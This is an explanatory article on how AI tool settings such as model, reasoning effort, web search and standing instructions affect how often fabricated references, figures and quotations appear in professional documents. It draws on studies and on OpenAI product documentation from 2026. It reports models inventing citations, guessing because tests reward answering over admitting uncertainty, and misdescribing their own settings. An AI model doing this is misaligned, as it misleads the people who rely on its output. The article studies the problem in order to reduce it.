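# How default settings in AI tools affect fabricated content in professional work

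## What fabricated content is and why settings can change it

Language models, the programs behind tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting likely words. Some of the references, quotations, figures and facts they produce are invented, but have the same form and tone as the real ones around them. This is often called "hallucination", but that word also covers ordinary errors. "Fabricated content" refers only to the invented material. How often it appears depends partly on settings that most people who use these tools at work never choose.

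One fabricated citation from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, lists nine authors, including Mario Paolone, Vijay Vittal and Costas Vournas. Its title is "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", and it gives a volume, issue and page range in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems* for 2020. A power-grid engineer would recognize the names and the journal. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which sorts 100 fabricated citations from the conference into types, classifies this one as "partial attribute corruption", meaning that it mixes real and invented elements and looks right until someone checks the details. Another type is "identifier hijacking", in which the reference uses another work's identifier, so the link leads to a real but unrelated paper. The crudest type, in which everything is invented, including authors with names like John Smith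 and Jane Doe, is probably the easiest to catch.

### The kinds of failure

A fabricated reference cites a work, court case or web page that does not exist, while a degraded reference cites a real work with wrong details, such as invented co-authors or a wrong identifier. *Compound Deception* puts some of both under partial attribute corruption, but they require different repairs. Someone correcting a degraded reference can find the real paper, read it and cite it properly. If the reference is fabricated, there is no paper to find, and the claim it was cited for may have no support at all. The auditors in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* made a similar distinction. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found it in no database, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

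Some references are hard to classify as real or fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, automatically compared each citation with two scholarly databases and scored the resemblance. They labelled high-scoring citations "existing", low-scoring ones "fabricated" and those in between "unresolved". The unresolved citations include real papers with incomplete details and invented ones that happen to resemble an unrelated record. When the team checked 35 of them by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear, so "unresolved" does not mean "nearly right". Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, has no such category and counts every citation below his match threshold as hallucinated. The two studies can therefore classify the same reference differently, which affects their fabrication rates.

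A sentence can also cite a real source that doesn't fully support it. *PICO Provenance Evaluating AI Traceability for EU Joint Clinical Assessments* (2026), a conference abstract on preparing European drug assessments with AI, distinguishes a fabricated claim from "overstated specificity", where the cited source is real but the statement is more precise than the source allows. Checking only that the source exists will not catch this error.

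Invented figures are common where a document lacks the requested number. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated survey of tools that pull data out of medical studies, describes models that made up participant numbers. It also describes models tuned on randomised trials that supplied typical trial details for documents that were not trials, because the expected format called for them. Models invent quotations in the same way, attributing words to a judge, patient or report that never used them.

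Ordinary mistakes, such as copying a figure from the wrong row of a real table, are different from fabrication. *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong* (2026), a list of failures in health economics, calls wrong values taken from genuine documents "confident mis-extraction". Miscounting the letters in a word is also a mistake, and nobody would look for its source. Readers can rarely tell from the output alone whether a model garbled a number or made one up. A workable rule is that a wrong figure is a mistake if the document contains the right one, and a fabrication if the document contains no such figure.

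### How a model comes to guess

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

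The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of text well. That text isn't labeled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account from the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates the limits of this training with pet photographs. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs because there is a pattern to find. However good it is, it cannot learn to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, a model can learn spelling and matching brackets from patterns in text, but it cannot work out an obscure date that way.

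Bibliographic references have a highly regular layout, and titles within a field follow a similarly regular style, but the particular combination of authors, title, year, volume and pages is close to arbitrary. Fabricated references look well made because a model can reproduce the layout and style almost perfectly even when it has to fill in the details with whatever is likely.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a theorem. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.) Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and sort it by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The theorem, in simplified form, is:

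error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, which is negligible. A model that has never seen the person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the year gives no date enough probability to count as valid. It therefore rejects the true dates along with the false ones, which misclassifies half the examples. Doubling that one-half error rate gives a bound of about one, and such a model does write a wrong date 364 times in 365.

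The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem. A companion result is that, for arbitrary facts, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen.

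This second result cannot fully explain invented references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that published papers are mentioned repeatedly, on home pages, on CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so few of them should be one-off facts. They suggest that models still invent references because a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. Rarity probably still matters for details such as the page range of a little-known article.

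### Why further training does not stop the guessing

Pretraining explains where the wrong details come from, but not why a finished product gives them when it could abstain (decline to answer or admit that it does not know). After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, which reduces fabrication. But they also choose between versions by their scores on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

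When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can only raise a model's score. A model that guesses that a stranger's birthday is 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so over thousands of questions it will outscore a model that abstains. Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that one gave little.

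Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

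At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 at this threshold, an error corrected in the 2026 version.) With 80 per cent confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0, there is no penalty for wrong answers, as in the usual test.

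The rule describes the best policy for a test-taker who knows how likely its answers are to be right. It was designed for tests, and a model in an office tool may not follow it just because someone pastes it into its instructions. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a real question, and that the right threshold varies, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. The threshold t should be very high for a citation in a court filing, but it can be low for a list of ideas that someone will research afterwards.

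None of this makes fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most work. Practical tools fall between that system and a model that always answers.

### What a rate is a rate of

Because a tool can decline to answer, "the tool fabricates 20 per cent of the time" is unclear unless it specifies whether the percentage is of all requests or only of those answered. For example, two tools could each receive 100 requests for one supporting reference and fabricate 20 per cent of their answers, but the one that declined more requests would produce fewer fabricated references.

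| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Requests answered with a reference | 100 | 40 |
| Requests declined | 0 | 60 |
| Fabricated references | 20 | 10 |
| Fabrication rate per request | 20% | 10% |
| Fabrication rate per answered request | 20% | 25% |

Tool B is twice as good per request but worse per answer, so users have more reason to doubt a reference from tool B. A vendor could accurately advertise either figure.

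Unresolved references make the rate even less certain. Suppose the person checking tool A's output can confirm 50 of the other 80 references but cannot settle the other 30. The rate is 20 per cent if the checker counts those 30 as real, 29 per cent (20 of 70) if the checker leaves them out, and 50 per cent if the checker counts them as invented.

The risk to a whole document is also higher than the rate per reference. If 5 per cent of references are fabricated and the errors are independent, a report with 20 references has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one fabricated reference.

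### The settings that matter

A tool's configuration is all the settings it used to produce an output. Each setting has a default, the value it takes when nobody changes it, so every output has a configuration even if nobody chose one. The vendor, an administrator at the employer, or whoever wrote a template may have set that default. In *Configuration over Content*, Campbell, Kallmes and Cichewicz ask whether the fabrication of references depends more on how specific the question is or on how someone has set up the tool.

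There are plausible routes by which each of these settings could act:

- The choice of model and version decides how much the system can recall from training, and how readily it abstains when recall fails.
- Reasoning effort, the amount of intermediate text a model may generate before it answers, gives it room to assemble related details and to test a candidate answer before committing to it.
- Web search and other forms of retrieval place text from actual documents in front of the model, so that it can copy a title or a figure it would otherwise have to reconstruct.
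- Temperature controls how often the software picks a continuation other than the most probable one, which adds randomness to names and digits where only one value is right (though the most probable value can be false too).
- The length of the supplied documents affects how much outside evidence the model has, and also how much irrelevant text surrounds the passage that counts.
- Standing instructions, the text that a vendor or employer places before every request, can permit "I don't know" or can demand ten references whatever the topic, and so push abstention up or down.
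- The way the screen presents an answer leaves the model's output as it was, but may change whether the reader opens the sources and catches an invention.

These routes can affect different measures. A setting that only makes a model abstain more often can lower the fabrication rate per request without making the answers it still gives more reliable. Retrieval could improve those answers. A better screen could keep a false citation out of the finished document without changing the fabrication rate per request or per answer.

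## Finding out which settings are in force

A consultant who signs a market report may know that a colleague drafted it with ChatGPT, but not which model was used or how long it reasoned. The colleague may not know either, because other people may have chosen some of the settings without telling anyone.

### Who sets a default

The vendor makes most of the choices. In ordinary ChatGPT chats, paying users pick a thinking level (Instant, Medium, High, Extra High or Pro, depending on their plan), and OpenAI decides which model answers at each level. OpenAI's model names run from Luna, the fastest and cheapest, through Terra and Sol to Astra, the most capable. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of 27 November 2026, someone who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every level up to Extra High but GPT-6 Astra at Pro. Choosing Pro therefore changes the model too,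 even though the levels look like a scale of effort.

In large organisations, administrators decide which models each role can use and can choose a default for the whole workspace, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* explained in September 2026. Colleagues with different roles can therefore have different menus. Administrators may also control automatic routing, which determines whether a request gets extra reasoning. OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off in these workspaces at launch, so members could not use it until an owner enabled it.

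Template authors set defaults for people they may never meet. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes, anyone who builds a workspace agent, a reusable assistant that colleagues share, has been able to choose its model and reasoning effort since May 2026. An author might choose low effort with short memos in mind, but a colleague can still use the agent for a market report.

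Users also choose settings themselves and then forget them. Paying ChatGPT users can save up to 5,000 characters of custom instructions, which the tool applies to later conversations. An instruction someone wrote in spring to stop the tool from hedging could still affect a report in November.

The on-screen labels only partly show which settings are in force. "Instant" describes speed, and OpenAI tells Enterprise customers that the model behind it can change. In the Business plan for smaller companies, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while the menu still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The person who signs the finished document usually sees none of these labels.

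A colleague who says they "used OpenAI's model in Word" could have used either of two products. OpenAI released a ChatGPT add-in for Microsoft Word on 17 September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Microsoft sells its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it offers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI's ChatGPT defaults do not necessarily apply in Copilot.

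### OpenAI's defaults in late 2026

The entries below cover ChatGPT, its Work mode for longer tasks, and the programming interface (API) through which a firm's own software calls a model. The API entry comes from OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. Anyone using Claude, Gemini or Copilot needs the equivalent information from Anthropic, Google or Microsoft.

| Product and plan | Model under the standard selection | Reasoning effort | Source and date |
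|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna; OpenAI's pages disagree | Instant, unless the user presses Think | OpenAI help page, 27 Nov 2026; OpenAI release notes, 7 Oct 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6.2, or GPT-6 where the update has not arrived | Instant, Medium or High; no starting level stated | OpenAI help page, 27 Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro | As Plus, except that the Pro level uses GPT-6 Pro | As Plus, with Extra High and Pro | OpenAI help page, 27 Nov 2026 |
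| ChatGPT Business | As the Pro plan | As the Pro plan, but ChatGPT can add reasoning under Instant | OpenAI help page, 27 Nov 2026; OpenAI Business page, undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Depends on the administrator | Depends on the administrator, including automatic routing | OpenAI Enterprise page, Sept 2026 |
| ChatGPT Work, Plus and Pro | For some users, GPT-6.1 Terra in place of GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium with Terra, Light with Sol | OpenAI release notes, 26 Oct 2026 |
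| API, GPT-6 Astra | The model that the request names | Five levels, from low to max | OpenAI developer page, undated |

Sources disagree about the default model on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, which matters to anyone whose staff use free accounts. OpenAI announced on 7 October that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the same, and GeekWeek later wrote that the October release had reached all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users. Yet seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans. The page also describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default, which was news in August, so the text is probably out of date. GPT-6 Luna is more likely to be the current default, but a careful record would give both the page and the date.

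The same help page does not give a temperature value or a way to change it, and it does not explain when ChatGPT searches the web. A ChatGPT user should therefore record the temperature as unknown and look in the answer for evidence of searching. Developers can read these settings in the request their software sends. If the request omits a setting, they have to look up the default for that model.

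By default, ChatGPT turns pasted text of more than 10,000 characters, roughly 1,600 English words, into an attachment. OpenAI extended this to Enterprise and Edu accounts on 4 August 2026, after introducing it on the other plans. One reason it gives is to stop large pastes from filling the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Users can reverse the conversion with a "Show in text field" button. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement whether the model receives the whole attachment or only parts of it.

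In the API, GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, divided into a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. A firm whose documents exceed the input limit has to cut or divide them, and whoever writes the software that does this decides which text the model doesn't receive.

### Changes that no user made

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant as the standard model in ChatGPT's ordinary chat for its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that Free and Go users would get GPT-5.6 Luna as their default that week. Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider for reasoning effort.

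OpenAI gave the updated GPT-5.6 Sol the same name as an existing model. It had tuned the new release for everyday conversation and kept the earlier one in Work and in Codex, its programming tool. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's technical and safety report for the update, calls them the July and August releases to tell them apart. If an analyst recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" on 7 August, her note would not show which release she had used. In OpenAI's own tests, the August models made fewer factual errors than the one they replaced, so an unrequested change can be an improvement. But a firm that had tested its staff's Plus accounts in July could no longer assume that its results applied to the tool they were using.

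The names diverged again on 23 November, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6.2, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for conversation, in the ordinary chat (Mynavi News, *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*, 2026). The models in Work and Codex stayed the same. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) points out that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the API version of GPT-6.2 Sol at its maximum effort, not the chat version. A buyer who applies that score to ChatGPT's chat is relying on a test of a different release, probably run at a different effort level.

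OpenAI has also changed how much reasoning users get by default. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* described an automatic selection switch that was on by default and chose a version of the model according to the complexity of the question. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users, except for safety purposes. Those who had left ChatGPT on Instant and relied on it to reason longer about hard questions now had to request longer reasoning themselves. Business users kept automatic switching, so leaving ChatGPT on Instant could produce different amounts of reasoning on different paid plans.

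Another change, on 26 October, affected both the default model and its effort level. OpenAI warned that some Plus and Pro users of Work might find that their default presets had changed from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light to GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium. "Medium" on one model does not necessarily mean more reasoning than "Light" on another.

The model menu is better evidence of which model a user selected than of which one answered. Some switches happen in the middle of a job. On the 200-dollar Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro automatically gets GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium instead, so two models could each write half of a long report. OpenAI has also used fallback models that never appear in the menu, such as GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which it introduced in July 2026 for people who had used up their allowance of the standard model.

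Choosing a named model instead of "Latest" gives some protection against a change of model. When OpenAI moved "Latest" to GPT-6, people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it, but OpenAI will reportedly withdraw that model from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. The model can also change in software that calls the API. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 Instant to developers under the name "chat-latest". A program that logs only that name does not record which model version it used.

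### Whether people keep the defaults

Defaults matter more because most people don't change them. The best-known figures come from August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with automatic routing, so that people no longer had to pick a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 per cent to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), quoting him, took the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the old model menu to move up from GPT-4o.

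That is a reasonable reading, especially for subscribers, who were paying for the service. But Altman's figures count people per day, so the share can be low even if many people switch models occasionally. If every Plus user opened ChatGPT daily and chose a reasoning model once a fortnight, the daily share would be about 7 per cent, even though all of them had changed the default. The figures also don't show why the others stayed with the standard model. Some may never have opened the menu, while others may have had a simple question.

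The rise is harder to interpret because it came when the software began choosing automatically. It suggests that a new default can change the behaviour of far more users than a menu does, but not that 24 per cent of subscribers had decided they wanted more reasoning. People may also have been trying out a new release. The figures cover consumer plans, not companies, and don't measure the accuracy of anyone's work.

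In its report on the August 2026 update, OpenAI wrote that it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect "the vast majority of usage". That supports the idea that most use stays at or near the bottom of the scale. However, OpenAI gave no percentage, and many of ChatGPT's billion weekly users ask simple questions, such as what the weather will be, while lawyers checking precedents might use it quite differently.

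People do change some settings. When OpenAI relaxed the default permissions for its health feature in September 2026, it said that more than 70 per cent of the feature's users already let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. Repeated permission requests are annoying, so people have a reason to look for the setting. Low reasoning effort doesn't interrupt users and, if anything, makes answers arrive sooner, so they have little reason to suspect that there is a setting to change.

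### Why the model's own account is poor evidence

ChatGPT may answer wrongly when asked which model it is, how hard it reasoned or whether it searched, because it produces that reply like any other, from its training and the text it has been given. That text includes the settings only if the vendor has put them there. Training is unlikely to supply them, since developers collect most of the training text before anyone has decided how to configure the product. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, for example, but OpenAI introduced it on 3 September, so it may only be able to guess its default reasoning effort.

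*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a small test by rhyannonjoy from March 2026, illustrates the problem for web search, though inconclusively. It compared an OpenAI search model's description of its own searching with the records that the API returned. The description gave the number of distinct sources as 12 in one run and 10 in another, and each answer cited only one. But a model can read a page without citing it, and the records came from separate runs through a different interface. Completed searches in those runs consistently returned 12 sources, so the claim of 12 may have been correct, but the user could not tell from the answer.

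The model added "2023" to some of the search queries that the API recorded, although the test took place in 2026. It apparently did so because 2023 was a familiar year from its training text. A model that gets the year wrong could get its own version wrong for the same reason.

A model may also have searched even when it cites nothing. In two of three runs, the model gave accurate live Bitcoin prices without a citation. A vendor's documentation may not match what its API does. OpenAI described an option for restricting searches to chosen websites, but the API rejected it in nearly every attempt rhyannonjoy made. These were a few runs by one person on older models, so the faults may be gone. They are still a reason to trust the record of a request, where one exists, over the model's description or the manual.

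### An inventory for one report

Suppose an analyst drafts a ten-page market report on 27 November 2026, in the ordinary chat of a ChatGPT Business workspace. She works inside a project, a shared folder with its own instructions. The analyst and her firm are invented, but the menus and limits are those OpenAI describes. She fills in a table like this one before she starts and again when she finishes.

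| Setting | Value | Who set it | How she confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and plan | ChatGPT Business, Chat mode | Employer chose the plan, analyst chose the mode | Account menu and mode selector |
| Model | "Latest", meaning GPT-6.2 that day | OpenAI | Screenshots of the model menu at start and finish |
| Reasoning effort | High | Analyst | Thinking slider in the same screenshots |
| Automatic reasoning under Instant | On, but not relevant at High | Nobody at the firm had changed it | "Higher intelligence" in the general settings |
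| Switch to another model | None noticed | OpenAI | No limit message appeared, which does not rule out a switch |
| Web search | Used for market size and competitors, unknown elsewhere | Analyst asked for it in those sections | Opened the links in the answers |
| Temperature | Unknown | OpenAI | Found no control or stated value |
| Supplied documents | Two annual reports and a 14,000-character brief | Analyst; ChatGPT turned the brief into an attachment | List of attachments in the conversation |
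| Personal instructions | "Be concise and sound confident" | Analyst, in March | Personal settings |
| Memory from earlier chats | From this project only | OpenAI, which allows no other setting in shared projects | Project settings |
| Project instructions | "Cite at least three sources per page" | Head of research | Opened the project's settings |
| OpenAI's own instructions | Unknown | OpenAI | Not visible to her |

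The analyst deliberately chose only a few of these values. She had forgotten her own instruction from March and hadn't known about the head of research's instruction to include at least 30 citations in a ten-page report, whether or not the evidence supports that many. She can raise both points before drafting, whereas an inventory compiled after a problem is discovered could only help explain it.

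"Unknown" is an acceptable entry. If she filled the temperature row with a figure from an old blog post, or with the model's own guess, the reviewer would have no reason to question it. She can exclude her personal settings by repeating a doubtful request in a temporary chat, which by default uses no memory, custom instructions or plugins. If the workspace's rules are unclear, an administrator can check which models her role allows.

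Several rows would change if she worked slightly differently. If she had used Work, she would have had a separate model menu with its own presets. A Standard seat includes 15 messages a month at the Pro level, shared between GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so if she had chosen that level for every draft, she would have needed another model after the fifteenth message. If she reopens the report in January, she will need a new inventory, because "Latest" may mean a different model by then.

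## Choosing the model and the reasoning effort

The analyst with the market report could change the model and the reasoning effort, two rows of her inventory, from a menu in seconds. Several teams have counted fabricated references while varying each setting. Differences between models are large and easy to establish. The effect of reasoning ranges from very large to none, and in one experiment it led a model to fabricate more.

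### Reasoning on, reasoning off and the free plan

Campbell and colleagues presented their audit in November 2026 at ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference in Vienna. They asked one widely used commercial model for a "comprehensive narrative review" of how common type 2 diabetes is in a whole national population, then in a South Asian female subgroup, and then in a narrow age band within that subgroup. They ran each of the three requests under five configurations, four on a paid plan with different combinations of reasoning and web search, and one on the free plan. If they ran each request once per configuration, they had 15 reviews. They checked all 152 references against the indexed literature.

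| Configuration | References | Fabricated | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan, reasoning on | 71 | 1 | 1% | 0.2–8% |
| Paid plan, reasoning off | 54 | 21 | 39% | 27–52% |
| Free plan | 27 | 5 | 19% | 8–37% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. They are too narrow because the method treats every reference as independent, whereas references in the same review come from the same run and may go wrong together. If the correlation within a review is 0.2, where 1 means that all its references succeed or fail together, the 54 references from the runs without reasoning give only about as much information as 21 independent ones. Their interval then widens to roughly 21–60 per cent, and the interval for the runs with reasoning widens to about 0.1–17 per cent. These intervals still don't overlap, but they would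 at a correlation of 0.3.

So reasoning probably did reduce fabrication in this model, but 15 reviews are too few to show precisely by how much. The free plan's result is harder to interpret because the plan may have differed from the paid one in model, reasoning and search all at once. Its interval also overlaps heavily with the one for reasoning off, so the audit provides no evidence that subscribers who leave reasoning off are safer from fabrication than free users.

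Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the authors do not name the model. They also pool the reasoning runs with and without web search, so search may have contributed to the 1 in 71 result. All three authors work for Nested Knowledge, which sells software for literature reviews, and they conclude that evidence synthesis needs "fit-for-purpose tools". Their commercial interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but it does make independent replication desirable.

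According to their title, settings govern fabrication and question complexity does not. Three questions about diabetes, a heavily studied disease, are not enough to support the claim about complexity. Naser reviews an earlier study by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Obscure subjects are apparently harder for a model, even if narrower questions about diabetes may not be.

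### Low effort still includes reasoning

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) found a much smaller effect in a much larger experiment, reported in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The model had no web search or other retrieval. Software then looked for each reference in scholarly databases.

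High effort raised the share of verified references from 78.3 to 84.8 per cent. The average gain per paper was 6.5 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.8 to 7.3), and gains ranged from 1.8 to 12 points across fields of research. Unresolved references fell from 12.4 to 6.8 per cent, or from about 2.5 to 1.4 in a list of 20. References that were neither verified nor unresolved were possible matches. The share with correct bibliographic details rose from 61.5 to 71.7 per cent.

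Campbell and colleagues found a gap of 37 points, while unresolved references fell by less than 6 points here. The difference is partly because they compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas GPT-5.5 still reasons at low effort. The summaries it returned of its reasoning had a median length of 74 words at low effort and 248 at high effort.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on legal questions without web search, at reasoning settings from off to high. They counted a claim as hallucinated if its cited source did not exist or did not support it. The rate was 46.4 per cent with reasoning off, 28.8 at low effort, 33.5 at medium and 25.7 at high. The change from off to low therefore accounts for 17.6 points of the 20.7-point drop between off and high. If GPT-5.5 behaves similarly, Mobini and her co-authors measured only the range in which effort makes less difference.

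That cannot be the whole explanation, because the drop is much smaller elsewhere in the same study. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average rate across law, research, medicine and programming only from 58.8 to 53.8 per cent, and its rate on medical guidelines rose slightly. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek's model scored about the same. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent from low effort to high. But it cited 1,073 distinct references at high effort and 734 at low effort, so at a similar rate the user has more bad references to find.

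Several other differences could widen the gap between the two reference studies:

- The diabetes reviews had no set number of references, so the model could stop early. GPT-5.5 had to find 20 every time, which may have pushed it past the papers it knew well.
- The diabetes audit counted fabricated references, while the fall for GPT-5.5 is in unresolved ones, some of which may be real.
- Some of the diabetes runs used web search, and none of the GPT-5.5 runs did.
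- Fifteen documents can produce an extreme result by chance. A thousand paired lists are much less likely to.

The larger study gives the better estimate of how much moving from low to high effort helps, but Mobini and colleagues point out that high effort may have steered the model towards highly cited or better indexed papers, which databases match more easily. On average, only about a third of the references in a low-effort list both reappeared at high effort and passed verification. Some of that turnover is ordinary variation between runs, but with only one run per setting, the study cannot show how much. If the model was choosing more famous papers, its references would be more likely to exist without being any more relevant.

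The reasoning summaries were a poor guide to quality. High-effort summaries contained more cautious language and more mentions of checking authors and titles. But within each effort level, lists whose summaries had more of these features were not consistently more accurate when checked. A line such as "making sure this paper exists" is therefore no reason to trust an answer, especially without retrieval, when the model can check only against its training.

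### When reasoning makes references worse

In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (January 2026), Niimi deliberately made a request that was hard to answer accurately. He asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where the best-known papers mostly appear at conferences. The prompt required the model to fill in every field and forbade any explanation, so the model could not answer that only three such articles existed. Twenty students looked up the 250 references from each condition.

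| Result, as a share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, medium | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabricated | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real, with accurate details | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

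(The last row can include papers from the first. Niimi also gives GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without reasoning as 8.8 per cent, but the count of 20 in 250 makes it 8.0.)

With little or no reasoning, both models mostly did not follow the instruction and returned real conference papers. With more reasoning they followed it far more often, partly by mislabeling conference papers as journal articles. Autoformer, a forecasting paper from NeurIPS, came back as an article in an IEEE journal with an invented volume, issue and page range. Such a degraded reference is worse for the reader than a correctly cited conference paper, which anyone can see is the wrong kind of source. Of the 57 outright fabrications that the two models produced with reasoning, 25 were supposed survey papers, whose titles are easy to make up for any topic.

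Accurate references became more common with GPT-5.2 and less common with Gemini, and the rise in fabrication was statistically clear only for Gemini. Few people at work deliberately set a task this awkward, but they can do it by accident, for example by asking for five randomised trials of a treatment that has had only two.

Reasoning can also spoil an answer that would have been right. The facts a model produces while reasoning can help it recall the right answer, but the model can also invent them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes sampling 100 reasoned answers per question and checking these intermediate facts. Answers that followed an invented fact were substantially less likely to be correct.

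Switching reasoning on can correct some wrong answers and make some right answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports both effects in a small open model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). On general-knowledge questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 24.7 to 31.6 per cent. It corrected 12.3 per cent of all answers but turned 5.4 per cent from right to wrong, which was more than a fifth of the answers that had been right without it.

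In other tests, error rates changed little with effort level. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an error rate between 4.8 and 5.0 per cent at every setting from none to high, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2 per cent without reasoning to around 8 per cent with it. The questions concern an artificial grid world and require little recall of publications, so the result is more relevant to reading a supplied document than to citing from memory. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, found more invention in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones. Yet a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate, and one model, gpt-oss-20b, did better at medium effort than at low. The difference between the two kinds of model may therefore be due more to how developers trained them than to the reasoning itself.

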